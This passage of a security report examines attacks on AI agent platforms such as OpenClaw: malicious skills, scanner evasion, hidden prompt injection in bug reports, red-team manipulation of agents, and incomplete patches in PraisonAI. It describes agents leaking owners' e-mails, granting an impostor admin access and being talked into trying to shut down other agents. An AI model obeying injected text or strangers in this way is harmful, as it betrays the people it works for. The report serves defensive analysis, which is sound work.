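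Suwansathit and colleagues' analysis shows that the text in the LLM context only persuaded the user, and the skill's malware ran on the user's machine. Stricter rules on the agent's commands would therefore not have stopped it. Their abstract incorrectly says that the skill ran its malware "entirely within the LLM context".

Other malicious skills contained instructions for the agent to run the command itself, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. This method doesn't require persuading a person, but unlike asking the user to run the command, it works only if the model complies and the owner's settings allow the command.

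### Hundreds of listings, few campaigns

The security company Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of these, 335 used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and files from Macs. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

Other counts from the same weeks differ. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between January 27 and February 1. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious, compared with 12% in Koi's check. New skills were appearing during the counts, and OpenSourceMalware had to extend the list in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) twice in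 two days.

These figures count listings, so they are a poor guide to the number of attackers or victims. Almost all of Koi's 341 skills belonged to one campaign, and Unit 42 describes a single publisher who put the same malware into most of a catalogue of skills. A listing may also have had anywhere from no downloads to thousands.

*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a larger figure from a news article, which reported that 26% of 31,000 skills had exploitable vulnerabilities. These skills are not necessarily malicious, because a vulnerability can result from an author's mistake.

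Trend Micro, another security company, analysed two copies of the stealer from OpenClaw skills. The program packaged files, credentials and a description of the machine, and sent them to the attacker's server. It did not take `.env` files, which often hold the keys for model services, and Trend Micro could not explain why. The criminals may have reused a general-purpose stealer without adapting it to target people who run agents.

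Unit 42 found skills that posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled job, which kept contacting the attacker's server even after the owner removed the skill.

### What ClawHub's screening missed and what it wrongly flagged

On February 2, VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many malware scanners, explained that these skills are hard to catch because a skill may contain only text, with the harmful program somewhere else. It wrote, "The malware is the workflow." VirusTotal was promoting its own tool for analysing what code does, but the yahoofinance skill fits the description, since neither of its routes put a program in the skill's own files.

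ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two of them, published on May 17, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered malware that steals data from Macs. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other, although both used the same fake prerequisite as more than 300 of the February skills.

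In a third skill, `omnicogg`, the attacker put the malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but in mid-May people could still download it and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

The remaining two skills made money without installing malware:

- `money-radar` compared banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Whenever someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, and the agent recommended them with links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a scan on the day of publication could not cover later recommendations.
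- `letssendit` told agents to pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, and sell when outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five cases show ways past the screening but not how often it fails. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products against these threats, including one from Koi.

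The screening also flagged harmless skills. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger writes that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 were appeals by authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. These figures don't give an error rate either, because they don't include the total number of skills checked, but they show how much work false alarms create.

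Both kinds of error probably occur because many legitimate skills need another program to work, so a request to install one is not suspicious in itself. A stricter scanner would catch more fake prerequisites but also flag more real ones. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does, which could expose a finance skill that contains no finance functions.

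### Six frameworks and 205 hostile requests

If no one installs an attacker's skill, the attacker still has to get the agent to follow hostile text. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 test cases. The cases fall into 13 categories that follow the course of an attack, from gathering information about a system to stealing or destroying data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the harmful task.

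| Framework | Supplier | All cases | Reconnaissance | Stealing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16% | 50% | 7% |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | 19% | 71% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 41% | 100% | 14% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 50% | 93% | 57% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 55% | 100% | 86% |

The table is not a fair ranking of the frameworks because they ran on different models. For example, OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. Two other comparisons better separate the effect of the framework from that of the model.

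When Wang and colleagues kept OpenClaw but changed the model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5, the number of successful attacks rose from 40 to 50. The agent carried out 4 of 14 requests for credentials, all of which it had refused with GPT-5.4 mini. But successful attacks in the category for exploring a system from the inside fell from 16 to 14 out of 29.

When Wang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.5 but changed the framework from OpenClaw to KimiClaw, the number of successful attacks rose from 50 to 84. The largest difference was in attempts to spread to other machines, which succeeded in 1 of 12 cases on OpenClaw and 8 of 12 on KimiClaw. They attribute this to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and longer sequences of actions. However, none of the 15 attempts to send data out succeeded on KimiClaw, compared with 3 on OpenClaw.

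In this small comparison, the framework made more difference than the model. But each comparison changes only one pair, and some categories have only about a dozen cases. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) is better designed for this question because it tests seven agent programs with the same four models.

The success rates also need careful reading because many of the test cases are ordinary administrative tasks, such as listing a machine's network connections, that an attacker would also find useful. An agent that does this for its owner is working correctly. Most of the cases also appear to be direct requests, so they measure what happens when an attacker can already give the agent orders. An attacker who can only put text on a web page has a harder task, because the text must make the agent abandon its owner's request and follow the attacker's.

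Wang and colleagues describe one such attack, on KimiClaw. While reviewing a code file, the agent followed instructions hidden in the comments instead of finishing the review. The researchers don't report how often this worked.

### Hidden text in a bug report

Closer evidence on hidden text comes from two penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe the tests, which their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two unnamed commercial agent products.

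The first product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in software projects on GitHub. Anyone allowed to file a bug report can write text that the assistant will read, but it starts work only when the project's owner adds a special tag to the report.

GitHub formats bug reports before displaying them, and a writer can include text that the formatted version hides. The owner sees a normal bug report, while the assistant reads the raw text with the hidden instructions. The IBM team used such instructions to make the assistant run commands. A filter allowed only certain commands, but some of those could start other programs. The team then connected from the assistant's container to its own server and found that the container had access to copies of other projects' code.

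The owner had approved only the visible part of the report, but the developers had treated the owner's tag as consent "to any and all actions performed by the agent". Hidden text weakens any approval step where the person and the model see different versions of a document.

The team had the product's source code, which sped up the work, but they believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. They tested an isolated copy of the service and don't report a success rate. The test is still some evidence that the attack is realistic, because the attacker needed only permission to file a bug report and an owner who wanted the bug fixed, with no stolen password, malicious skill or careless click on a strange link.

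### Agents of Chaos and Steinberger's reply

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what people could persuade an agent to do over a longer period in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an e-mail account, a lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

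The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent to provide a list of 124 e-mails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an e-mail, but disclosed it when asked for the whole e-mail.

A researcher also changed a Discord display name to match an owner's. In the channel they had already been using, the agent compared the permanent account IDs and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. OpenClaw's channel adapters had also trusted changeable names, but that error was in the code rather than in the model's decision.

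In the case closest to prompt injection, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the text, sometimes using Ash's own explanation, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

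Other attacks failed. One agent decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on. It also rejected more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake system tags. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw decoded disguised commands and acted on them. Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model, the wording and the situation.

Steinberger objected strongly in his post that the researchers had run OpenClaw with administrator rights, "disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing", and then presented the results as what users get by default. He added that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent.

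Steinberger is largely right about the setup. Shapira and colleagues state that they gave the agents unrestricted shell access, "in contrast to the default settings", and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. Steinberger says they added an acknowledgement only after publication. According to the project's summary page (Shapira et al., 2026), the agents were also instructed to be helpful to any researcher who asked. This favoured the attackers because it made the agents more likely to give a stranger their owner's e-mail.

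The reply is less convincing about the sandbox, because OpenClaw leaves it off by default and a typical owner would not have had it either. The agents also ran in virtual machines, away from anyone's personal computer, so they were more isolated than many owners' agents are.

Many of the failures did not depend on administrator rights or the shell. An agent needs only mailbox access to disclose an e-mail, and sandboxing its commands would not prevent that. The most important condition was that strangers could talk to the agents, so most of the cases do not apply directly to an agent that only its owner can talk to. But an agent that manages e-mail still reads messages from strangers, and the study includes one test of this. A researcher e-mailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but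 they checked it by asking the Discord account that the e-mail had called compromised.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They did not record every failed attempt, so their results do not give a failure rate. The study is good evidence that determined people can manipulate an agent they can talk to, but it does not show how often an ordinary OpenClaw installation would fail.

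### Which flaws need the model to act

All these attacks need the model to do something for the attacker, but many flaws in agent software do not. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" if an attacker can exploit it only through something the model does. The model might write code that the software runs, choose a harmful tool call, or produce text that another part of the program handles unsafely.

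One study covered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used in AI. Five researchers reconstructed how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 41 of the exploits needed a language model to act. Another 75 vulnerabilities were in software that uses language models but could be exploited without the model acting, and the researchers classed the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to language models.

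| What the model does in the 41 cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the software runs | 20 |
| Writes a database query that the software runs | 7 |
| Chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 |
| Writes text that the software displays unsafely | 4 |
| Produces output that other code misreads | 3 |

The 41 cases are only 1.4% of the collection, but the share would probably be higher among agent platforms alone, since the 230 components include many general machine learning tools. Of the 41 flaws, 21 are rated critical. Ma and colleagues report that this rate is higher than for conventional vulnerabilities, but they give the difference as 30.3 percentage points in their abstract and 35.1 in their results section.

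The second product in the IBM tests had both kinds of weakness. It let users build their own agents, and the team asked the model to write and run code that would connect the server to an outside machine. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The team then found a debugging screen that let users run code directly on the server. A more cautious model might have refused the team's request, but it could not have stopped users from running code through the debugging screen.

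Among the earlier cases, an attacker needs the model's cooperation to escape from CrewAI's weak sandbox or to combine the MCP Git server with a file tool. An attacker does not need it for the depthfirst attack on OpenClaw, or to exploit the LangGraph search filter, Paperclip's company import or Ruflo's open bridge. Attackers also did not need it to exploit the flaws in live Langflow and Flowise servers. How easily a model can be misled does not matter for those flaws, because the attacker sends a request straight to the software. The yahoofinance skill belongs to neither group, because it exploited a person's trust rather than a software flaw.

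To make their tests repeatable, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed examples of harmful model output. Their study therefore shows what the software does with such output, but not how often a model would produce it. Severity scores also do not establish how likely a model is to follow an attacker's instructions.

### When a link works only some of the time

A model may refuse hostile text on one occasion and follow it on the next, whereas a missing login check lets an attacker in every time. A chain that relies on hostile text is therefore less reliable if the attacker has only one chance. If the attacker can try again, even a low success rate may be enough.

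If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can spread attempts across many agents. If 1,000 agents read a page whose attack succeeds 1% of the time, it will succeed against about ten of them. That can be enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but an attacker targeting one company needs a higher success rate or more attempts.

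An attack that chains two unreliable steps takes more attempts than either step alone, and how many more depends on whether the attacker can keep what the first step produced. If each step works 10% of the time and every failure means starting again, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If the first step yields a token that stays valid, the attacker can retry only the second step, and the average falls to 20 attempts, ten for each step. Replacing stolen tokens quickly therefore makes the full attack harder to complete, even if each step works as often as before.

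The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. A model that refuses a text once may refuse it every time, in which case repeating it achieves nothing. In the case of Ash's constitution, however, the researcher learned from each refusal, so later attempts had a better chance of success than earlier ones.

Attackers can also practise out of the victim's sight, so the victim may see only the attempt that works. The GitHub assistant was publicly available and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the text in a private project before using it on a valuable one. If the platform is open source, the attacker can install a copy and practise on that.

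A series of refusals is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the trick with fake system tags worked 10% of the time, there would still be a 23% chance that 14 independent attempts would all fail. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to that model and that kind of text.

Owners can make retrying harder by limiting how many messages a stranger may send, keeping a record of suspicious requests that carries over to new conversations, and checking the logs for repeated refusals. Ash had already recognised the impostor in one channel, but the second attempt succeeded because the warning did not carry over to the new channel. Removing a tool the agent does not need is more dependable, because the agent then cannot call it however the attacker rewords the text.

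## PraisonAI: a fix that closed one path and left another

Retrying helps an attacker when a step depends on a model's behavior. It should not help against a software flaw that developers have fixed, but a fix may block only the reported attack. PraisonAI, an open-source Python platform for running teams of agents, is a well-documented case. In spring 2026, its developers needed four fixes to stop it from loading untrusted code, because each of the first three left another way to get such code loaded.

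### Why one fix may not be enough

An advisory names the first fixed version of a program, and the discoverer often supplies a proof of concept, a small demonstration of the attack. If the demonstration fails on the fixed version, developers may conclude that the flaw is gone, although they have tested only one route to it. Qi, Li and Wang (2026) note in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* that reports often identify a single attack path, so developers patch that path first and find the others later.

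Qi and colleagues examined 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches. They found 1,646 with more than one patch, and judged that the first patch was incomplete in 641 of them, or 2.6% of all the CVEs examined. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only cases where the later patch appears under the same CVE. It would miss cases like PraisonAI's, where the missed paths received their own CVEs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite earlier research that put the share at 12%, using a broader definition that includes patches with new mistakes.

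Liu and colleagues studied 26 such fixes in the Linux kernel. In some, the symptoms of a crash had misled the developers, and in others the developers made a new error while writing the patch. In a third group, they understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere, as PraisonAI's developers did.

### Four CVEs for one rule

PraisonAI users can define their own tools in a file called `tools.py`. When PraisonAI started, it ran any copy of this file it found in the current folder, without the user's approval. Like the hypothetical add-on loader at the start of this report, it relied on the owner being the only person who could have put the file there. But the folder might be a shared project or a copy of a stranger's repository.

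| CVE | Date of CVE entry | Where PraisonAI loaded the code | Listed as fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | April 10 | `tool_resolver.py` | 4.5.128 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-40287 | April 14 | `tool_resolver.py` and `api/call.py` | 4.5.139 | 8.4 |
| CVE-2026-44334 | May 8 | `templates/tool_override.py` | 4.6.32 | 8.4 |
| CVE-2026-47398 | July 21 | `agents_generator.py` | 4.6.40 | 8.1 |

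The first fix evidently did not work, because OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) describes the same component still loading the file in versions up to 4.5.138. The second fix added a check meant to let PraisonAI load the file only if the operator had turned on a particular setting. The developers added this check to two source files but missed a third file that did the same job as those two.

The missed path was more dangerous than the one the fix closed. It was in the part of PraisonAI that runs "recipes", or packaged workflows. According to OSV's *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj*, the recipe server required no login by default and accepted recipes from any GitHub repository, then ran the tool file that came with them. An attacker who could reach the server therefore didn't need to put a file on it first. The code ran before any model was involved, so a cautious model could not have prevented the attack.

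Despite this difference, both flaws have a CVSS severity score of 8.4 because the assessors rated both as local attacks. The advisory describes the second as an attack over a network. If the assessors had rated it that way, its score would have been 9.8.

The third fix was more ambitious. The developers tried to route tool loading through one guarded place, which OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) calls a "chokepoint refactor". Suwansathit and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy for OpenClaw, but it protects only the code that uses it. Two functions in another file still loaded code directly, from a location given in a settings file, and the developers did not add the check to them until version 4.6.40.

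PraisonAI's developers made a similar mistake with a different flaw, in functions that handled files for MCP clients. The advisory named four vulnerable functions, but the developers repaired only three, according to the security company Rapid7. The fourth, and two neighbours that the advisory had not mentioned, still let a stranger read files on the host. The developers also left unchanged the shared code that passed unchecked arguments to all these functions, even though the advisory had identified it as a root cause.

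### Testing the second path

In *Beyond the Patch*, independent researcher Garware (2026) used the PraisonAI case to test whether a fix restores the rule or only blocks the reported attack. Garware ran two probes on each version. The first repeated the original attack on `tool_resolver.py`, and the second tried to load a file through `tool_override.py`. The planted file was harmless and only left a marker showing it had run.

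A missing marker can mean that the guard worked, but also that the test was broken, for instance because it called a function that no longer existed. Garware therefore paired each probe with a positive control, an authorised action that has to succeed. For PraisonAI, the control was to turn on the operator's setting and check that the file then loaded. Each run ended in one of three verdicts:

- "Violation" means that the control succeeded and the forbidden action did too.
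- "No violation observed" means that the control succeeded and the forbidden action had no effect.
- "Inconclusive" means that the control failed, whatever else happened.

The last rule is cautious, and Garware accepts that it can hide a real violation when an unrelated part of the test fails. To check the test, Garware ran it in 14 prepared situations, 12 of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a failed control or a marker left over from an earlier run. The test gave the expected verdict in all 14.

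| PraisonAI version | Original attack (CVE-2026-40287) | Second path (CVE-2026-44334) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

In version 4.6.31, a developer who retested only the original attack would have concluded that the flaw was fixed, but the file still ran through the second path.

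Operators who installed 4.5.139, the version the advisory lists as containing the fix, were still open to the original attack. Garware inspected the published packages and found that the check first appeared in 4.5.140.

Version 4.6.32 produced two clean results even though the functions in `agents_generator.py` were still unguarded, so "no violation observed" guarantees little. Garware mentions this third path but did not test it, believing it had no patch. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists 4.6.40 as the fix. The same entry reproduces a table that calls the finding "unfixed", which may have caused the error.

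Garware's probes call PraisonAI's internal functions directly, so they don't show that an outsider could reach those functions. The discoverer's advisory partly fills this gap by documenting a test in which a web request made a running server execute the file. But that test used a recipe stored on the same machine. For the version that fetches a recipe from GitHub, the advisory gives instructions but doesn't document a test.

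A more serious limit is that Garware already knew where the second path was, because the advisory had named it six months earlier. The study shows that a suitable test would have caught the incomplete fix, but not that a developer without the advisory would have thought to write it. Garware did not measure how long it takes to find a second path. Garware ran all the tests, with AI assistance, and nobody else has reproduced them.

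### Five fixes tested before and after

Garware also tested five fixes in three other frameworks, comparing a vulnerable version with a later one. In each case the probe broke the rule in the older version and had no effect in the newer one.

| Framework and flaw | What the older version allowed | Violation in | None observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, CVE-2026-50181 | Reading and writing files outside the permitted folder | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
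| Langroid, CVE-2026-54769 | Reaching dangerous Python functions from an expression | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid, CVE-2026-54771 | Starting a tool with a forged sender | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, CVE-2026-76832 | Reading files outside the permitted folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-37007 | Writing files outside the permitted folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

These tests varied the input but did not try a second path through the code, so they do not show that the five fixes are complete. Finding one incomplete fix among six flaws therefore does not establish a rate of one in six. Garware also chose the cases by hand, looking for recent flaws that were easy to reproduce offline, and draws no conclusion about how common incomplete fixes are.

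The evidence is strongest for the Langroid expression and sender flaws, because Garware both called the functions directly and sent hostile messages through the framework's normal message handling. The three file tests used direct calls and ran only on Windows, where file paths work differently from Linux. Garware had reported the Langroid file flaw and used it only to calibrate the method.

The expression flaw also shows why the rule has to be stated precisely. Langroid has a default mode that restricts expressions and a more permissive trusted mode. Garware's probe succeeded in trusted mode on versions with earlier fixes, but those fixes were meant for the default mode, so Garware did not count them as incomplete.

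### A fixed version that nobody had recorded

The CrewAI flaw in the table has a severity score of 9.8, but its official entry doesn't list a fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026) lists versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a test release, as affected and identifies the fix only by a source code change. According to Garware, third-party databases therefore treated any later release as safe.

Version 1.11.0 came later and was still vulnerable. Garware's probe wrote a file outside the permitted folder in that version but failed in 1.11.1, where a check on the file's final location first appeared. Garware did not test every pre-release between the two, so an earlier version may also be safe, but 1.11.1 is the earliest for which operators have evidence.

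The misleading version limit is in the official description, although Garware blames the databases for the mistake. The highest version listed may have been the newest the discoverer tested. As with Paperclip's conflicting records, a scanner that relied on the entry could mark a vulnerable installation as safe. Database maintainers can avoid the error by leaving the fixed version blank until someone has found the release that contains the change.

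### What a better regression test checks

Developers use regression tests to check that a repaired fault does not return. For a security fix, the test usually repeats the reported attack. Qi and colleagues recommend also checking that normal functions still work and that the patch has not introduced a new flaw.

Garware's method also covers the other paths. The developer first writes down the rule that the attack broke, without naming any particular function. For PraisonAI, the rule would be that no untrusted tool file runs without the operator's permission. The developer then looks for every piece of code that could break the rule and writes a probe and a positive control for each. The tests should fail on the old version; if they don't, they aren't detecting the flaw. The developer should also run them on the package that users will download, which would have exposed the missing check in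 PraisonAI 4.5.139.

Finding all the paths is the hard part, and older automated tools do it poorly. Qi and colleagues tested seven detection models on code from incomplete fixes, and none reached 50% accuracy. Many of the models gave a function the same label before and after its repair because the patch had changed so little. Searching for code that resembles the repaired code is more promising. Liu and colleagues used this approach on 1,615 Linux kernel CVEs and found two incomplete fixes that nobody had noticed.

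Qi and colleagues left out large language models, which may have seen the published patches during training. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence on them. When researchers asked models to repair a 2023 flaw in the data software InLong, some of the patches also protected a second path that was still open in the official software. The researchers had not told the models to look for that path, which InLong's developers closed in June 2026. However, the study found that models were still limited in their ability to repair flaws of this kind, so a developer would need to test the models' patches as well.

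Developers can also reduce the number of places that need a check. CrewAI told the CERT Coordination Center that more than 20 of its tools now use the same two functions to check file paths and web addresses. A mistake in a shared function affects every tool that uses it, as happened with CrewAI's address check, but repairing that function fixes them all. Developers still need a test that fails when somebody adds a tool without the check, or they may repeat what happened after PraisonAI's refactor.

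### When a closed link is still available

An incomplete fix matters more when an attacker can combine flaws. Suppose an attacker can write files to the folder where PraisonAI runs but cannot execute them. On its own, this flaw looks moderate. An operator who has installed version 4.6.31 and read that PraisonAI no longer loads unknown tool files might reasonably postpone fixing it.

The attacker could still have used the planted file. The code that the fix missed looked for `tools.py` in the working folder, as well as the file that came with a recipe, and ran it every time the server executed a recipe. The second half of the chain therefore remained, and only later received a separate CVE. Developers may make the same error and give a flaw a low priority because an earlier fix seems to have made it harmless.

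Publishing a fix can also help attackers find what it missed. The change shows which action the developers consider dangerous, and anyone can search the rest of an open-source program for the same action. The discoverer of PraisonAI's second path had a working demonstration on April 25, eleven days after the CVE entry for the first. The fixed version came out with an advisory on May 6, so operators who had installed every recorded fix were still vulnerable from at least April 25 until May 6.

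Operators cannot check every path themselves, but they can avoid relying on a single fix. Requiring a login for PraisonAI's recipe server would have kept strangers from using the missed path over the network. Restricting who can write to its working folder would have made it harder to plant a file there, whichever part of the program later loaded it.

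## OpenClaw's security reports: triage, disclosure and time to patch

OpenClaw's maintainers received about twelve security reports a day in the first four months of 2026 and rejected more than half. They judge reports against a written trust model, which settles many of them quickly but can hide the combined effect of several weaknesses. When the maintainers fix a flaw from an accepted report, attackers can read the fix in the open-source code before most users have installed it.

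### 1,309 reports in under four months

Steinberger gave the project's own figures in the post on OpenClaw's website where he also responded to *Agents of Chaos*. The figures cover January 10 to April 30, 2026, and come from GitHub, where maintainers either publish a report as an advisory or close it. The middle row below was calculated by subtraction.

| Severity shown | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
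|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 (54%) | 28 |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 (57%) | 28 |

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report's rating is to "critical", the more likely the report is to be nonsense. AI-written reports are probably part of the reason. Trail of Bits, a security company that later audited OpenClaw, says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that language models rate everything critical unless given explicit guidance. But the table may exaggerate the difference. If maintainers lower a genuine report's rating before publishing it, that report leaves the critical row, while a report they close can keep the rating its author chose.

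Outsiders can read the published advisories, but they can't check the closed reports in the same way. Steinberger also doesn't explain how he counted duplicate reports. For example, Ethiack and depthfirst both reported the January token theft, which has one advisory.

His examples of bad reports include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" and the complaint that plugins execute code, which they are designed to do. OpenClaw's trust model lists another kind, which claims that signature checks are missing on incoming Discord webhooks, although OpenClaw's code has no such webhooks.

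Other projects had the same trouble. In January the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because so many reports sounded technical but contained nothing an attacker could use. But some reports produced with AI are useful. Fort wrote in February, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that his company's AI system had found 15 flaws in OpenClaw and helped to fix them, though AISLE has an interest in advertising this.

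The quality of security reports varies widely between projects. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites confirmation rates ranging from about 5% for curl in 2025 to 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library. By 2026, curl's maintainer described a high volume of good reports. OpenClaw's maintainers published 41% of the reports they received, so a team that discarded every report that looked AI-written would have missed many real flaws.

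### One trusted person per agent

The maintainers assume one trusted owner, or one team whose members trust each other, and they also use this assumption to decide which reports count as flaws. They treat anyone who logs in to the gateway as a trusted operator and generally accept a report only if it shows somebody getting past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

| What a report shows | Ruling | Reason |
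|---|---|---|
| Hostile text makes the agent misuse a tool it may use | Not a flaw | The text bypassed no login, policy or sandbox |
| One user of a gateway reads another user's chats | Not a flaw | Everyone on a gateway shares one trust boundary |
| A command runs on the host without a prompt, under default settings | Not a flaw | The default is intentional |
| Someone who can edit the gateway's settings files takes control | Not a flaw | That person counts as a trusted operator |
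| The model changes protected settings through an owner's tool | Flaw, rated high | The model is not a trusted party |

The last ruling concerns the settings guard, whose list of forbidden settings was incomplete. OSV's copy of the advisory keeps the high rating because the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. Only owners could use the tool, so the maintainers might have dismissed the report as an owner changing their own settings. The trust model can therefore also give maintainers reasons to accept a report.

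The best argument for such a model is that an agent platform has to do things that would be alarming in other software. If running commands counted as a vulnerability, the maintainers could fix it only by removing the product's main function. Even justified hardening involves trade-offs. Steinberger writes that the team accepted some loss of function for people with a single machine to address threats from multiple users, which most owners never face.

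Writing down what counts as a security issue also saves triage work. *Not a security issue* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl, whose policy lists sixteen kinds of bug that do not count as security issues and explains why for each. One scanner crashed curl with a 150,000-line settings file, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug because an attacker would need control of the user's settings. Nesbitt saw less noise than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy, but gives no count. Trail of Bits also found that a project's own security documentation greatly reduced false alarms.

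### The users outside the model

The usual objection is that people don't use OpenClaw the way the model assumes. Steinberger himself writes that companies run it in production. OpenClaw's blog promotes a multiplayer feature and an enterprise platform for "sensitive environments", and says that Microsoft built its Autopilot product on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's roles for teammates are not a security boundary, so bypassing one may matter a great deal to an employer without counting as a flaw to the maintainers. Colleagues who trust each other may still have different rights to salary data or customer files, and a criminal can take over one employee's account. The maintainers can reply that their security model covers teams whose members trust each other, and that they tell anyone hosting several organisations to give each one its own gateway. This answers the objection in principle, but both risks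 remain within a company.

An early copy of OpenClaw's security policy also treats public internet exposure, and any use that the documentation advises against, as out of scope. The developers can fairly limit what they promise this way, but the policy's scope is a poor guide to users' risk because scans found tens of thousands of gateways visible on the internet.

OpenClaw's maintainers wrote the model they use to judge reports about their own code, and they publish the resulting statistics. Most open-source projects work this way, and nobody has shown that OpenClaw's team closed reports in bad faith. But reviewers can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic at first marked the report on its MCP Git server "informative" and accepted the problem only after Cyata had shown a route to code execution. An outside reviewer could test OpenClaw's decisions by reassessing a random sample of the 746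 closed reports, taking into account how companies now use the software.

### Why a chain can fail triage piece by piece

Steinberger's list of silly reports includes "if I already have the token I can do bad things." On its own, such a report should be rejected, because the token is meant to give its holder the owner's powers. In January, however, an attacker could steal the token with a link, and the depthfirst researcher then used those powers to turn off the approval prompts and the sandbox.

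Suppose one researcher had reported the theft and another had reported that the token could turn off the safeguards. Following the rules, a maintainer would accept the first report and close the second. Fixing the theft would end that attack, but the token would keep all its powers, so another leak, such as the one in the Mac app in March, could be just as harmful.

The rule about settings files has a similar gap. It treats anyone who edits them as trusted, which is reasonable because normally only the owner can. In Claw Chain, however, the write race could let sandboxed code change those files. A report that a changed settings file can disable the sandbox describes expected behaviour until someone finds a way for an untrusted program to change the file.

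Combined settings cause the same difficulty. The unsigned blog oolong-tea-2026, a weak source, examined eight OpenClaw bugs and found three that appear only with particular combinations of settings, such as a gateway with no login that the owner also shares through the networking service Tailscale. At least four of the eight are harmless while the gateway stays local. A reviewer who tests each report on a default installation would miss such bugs.

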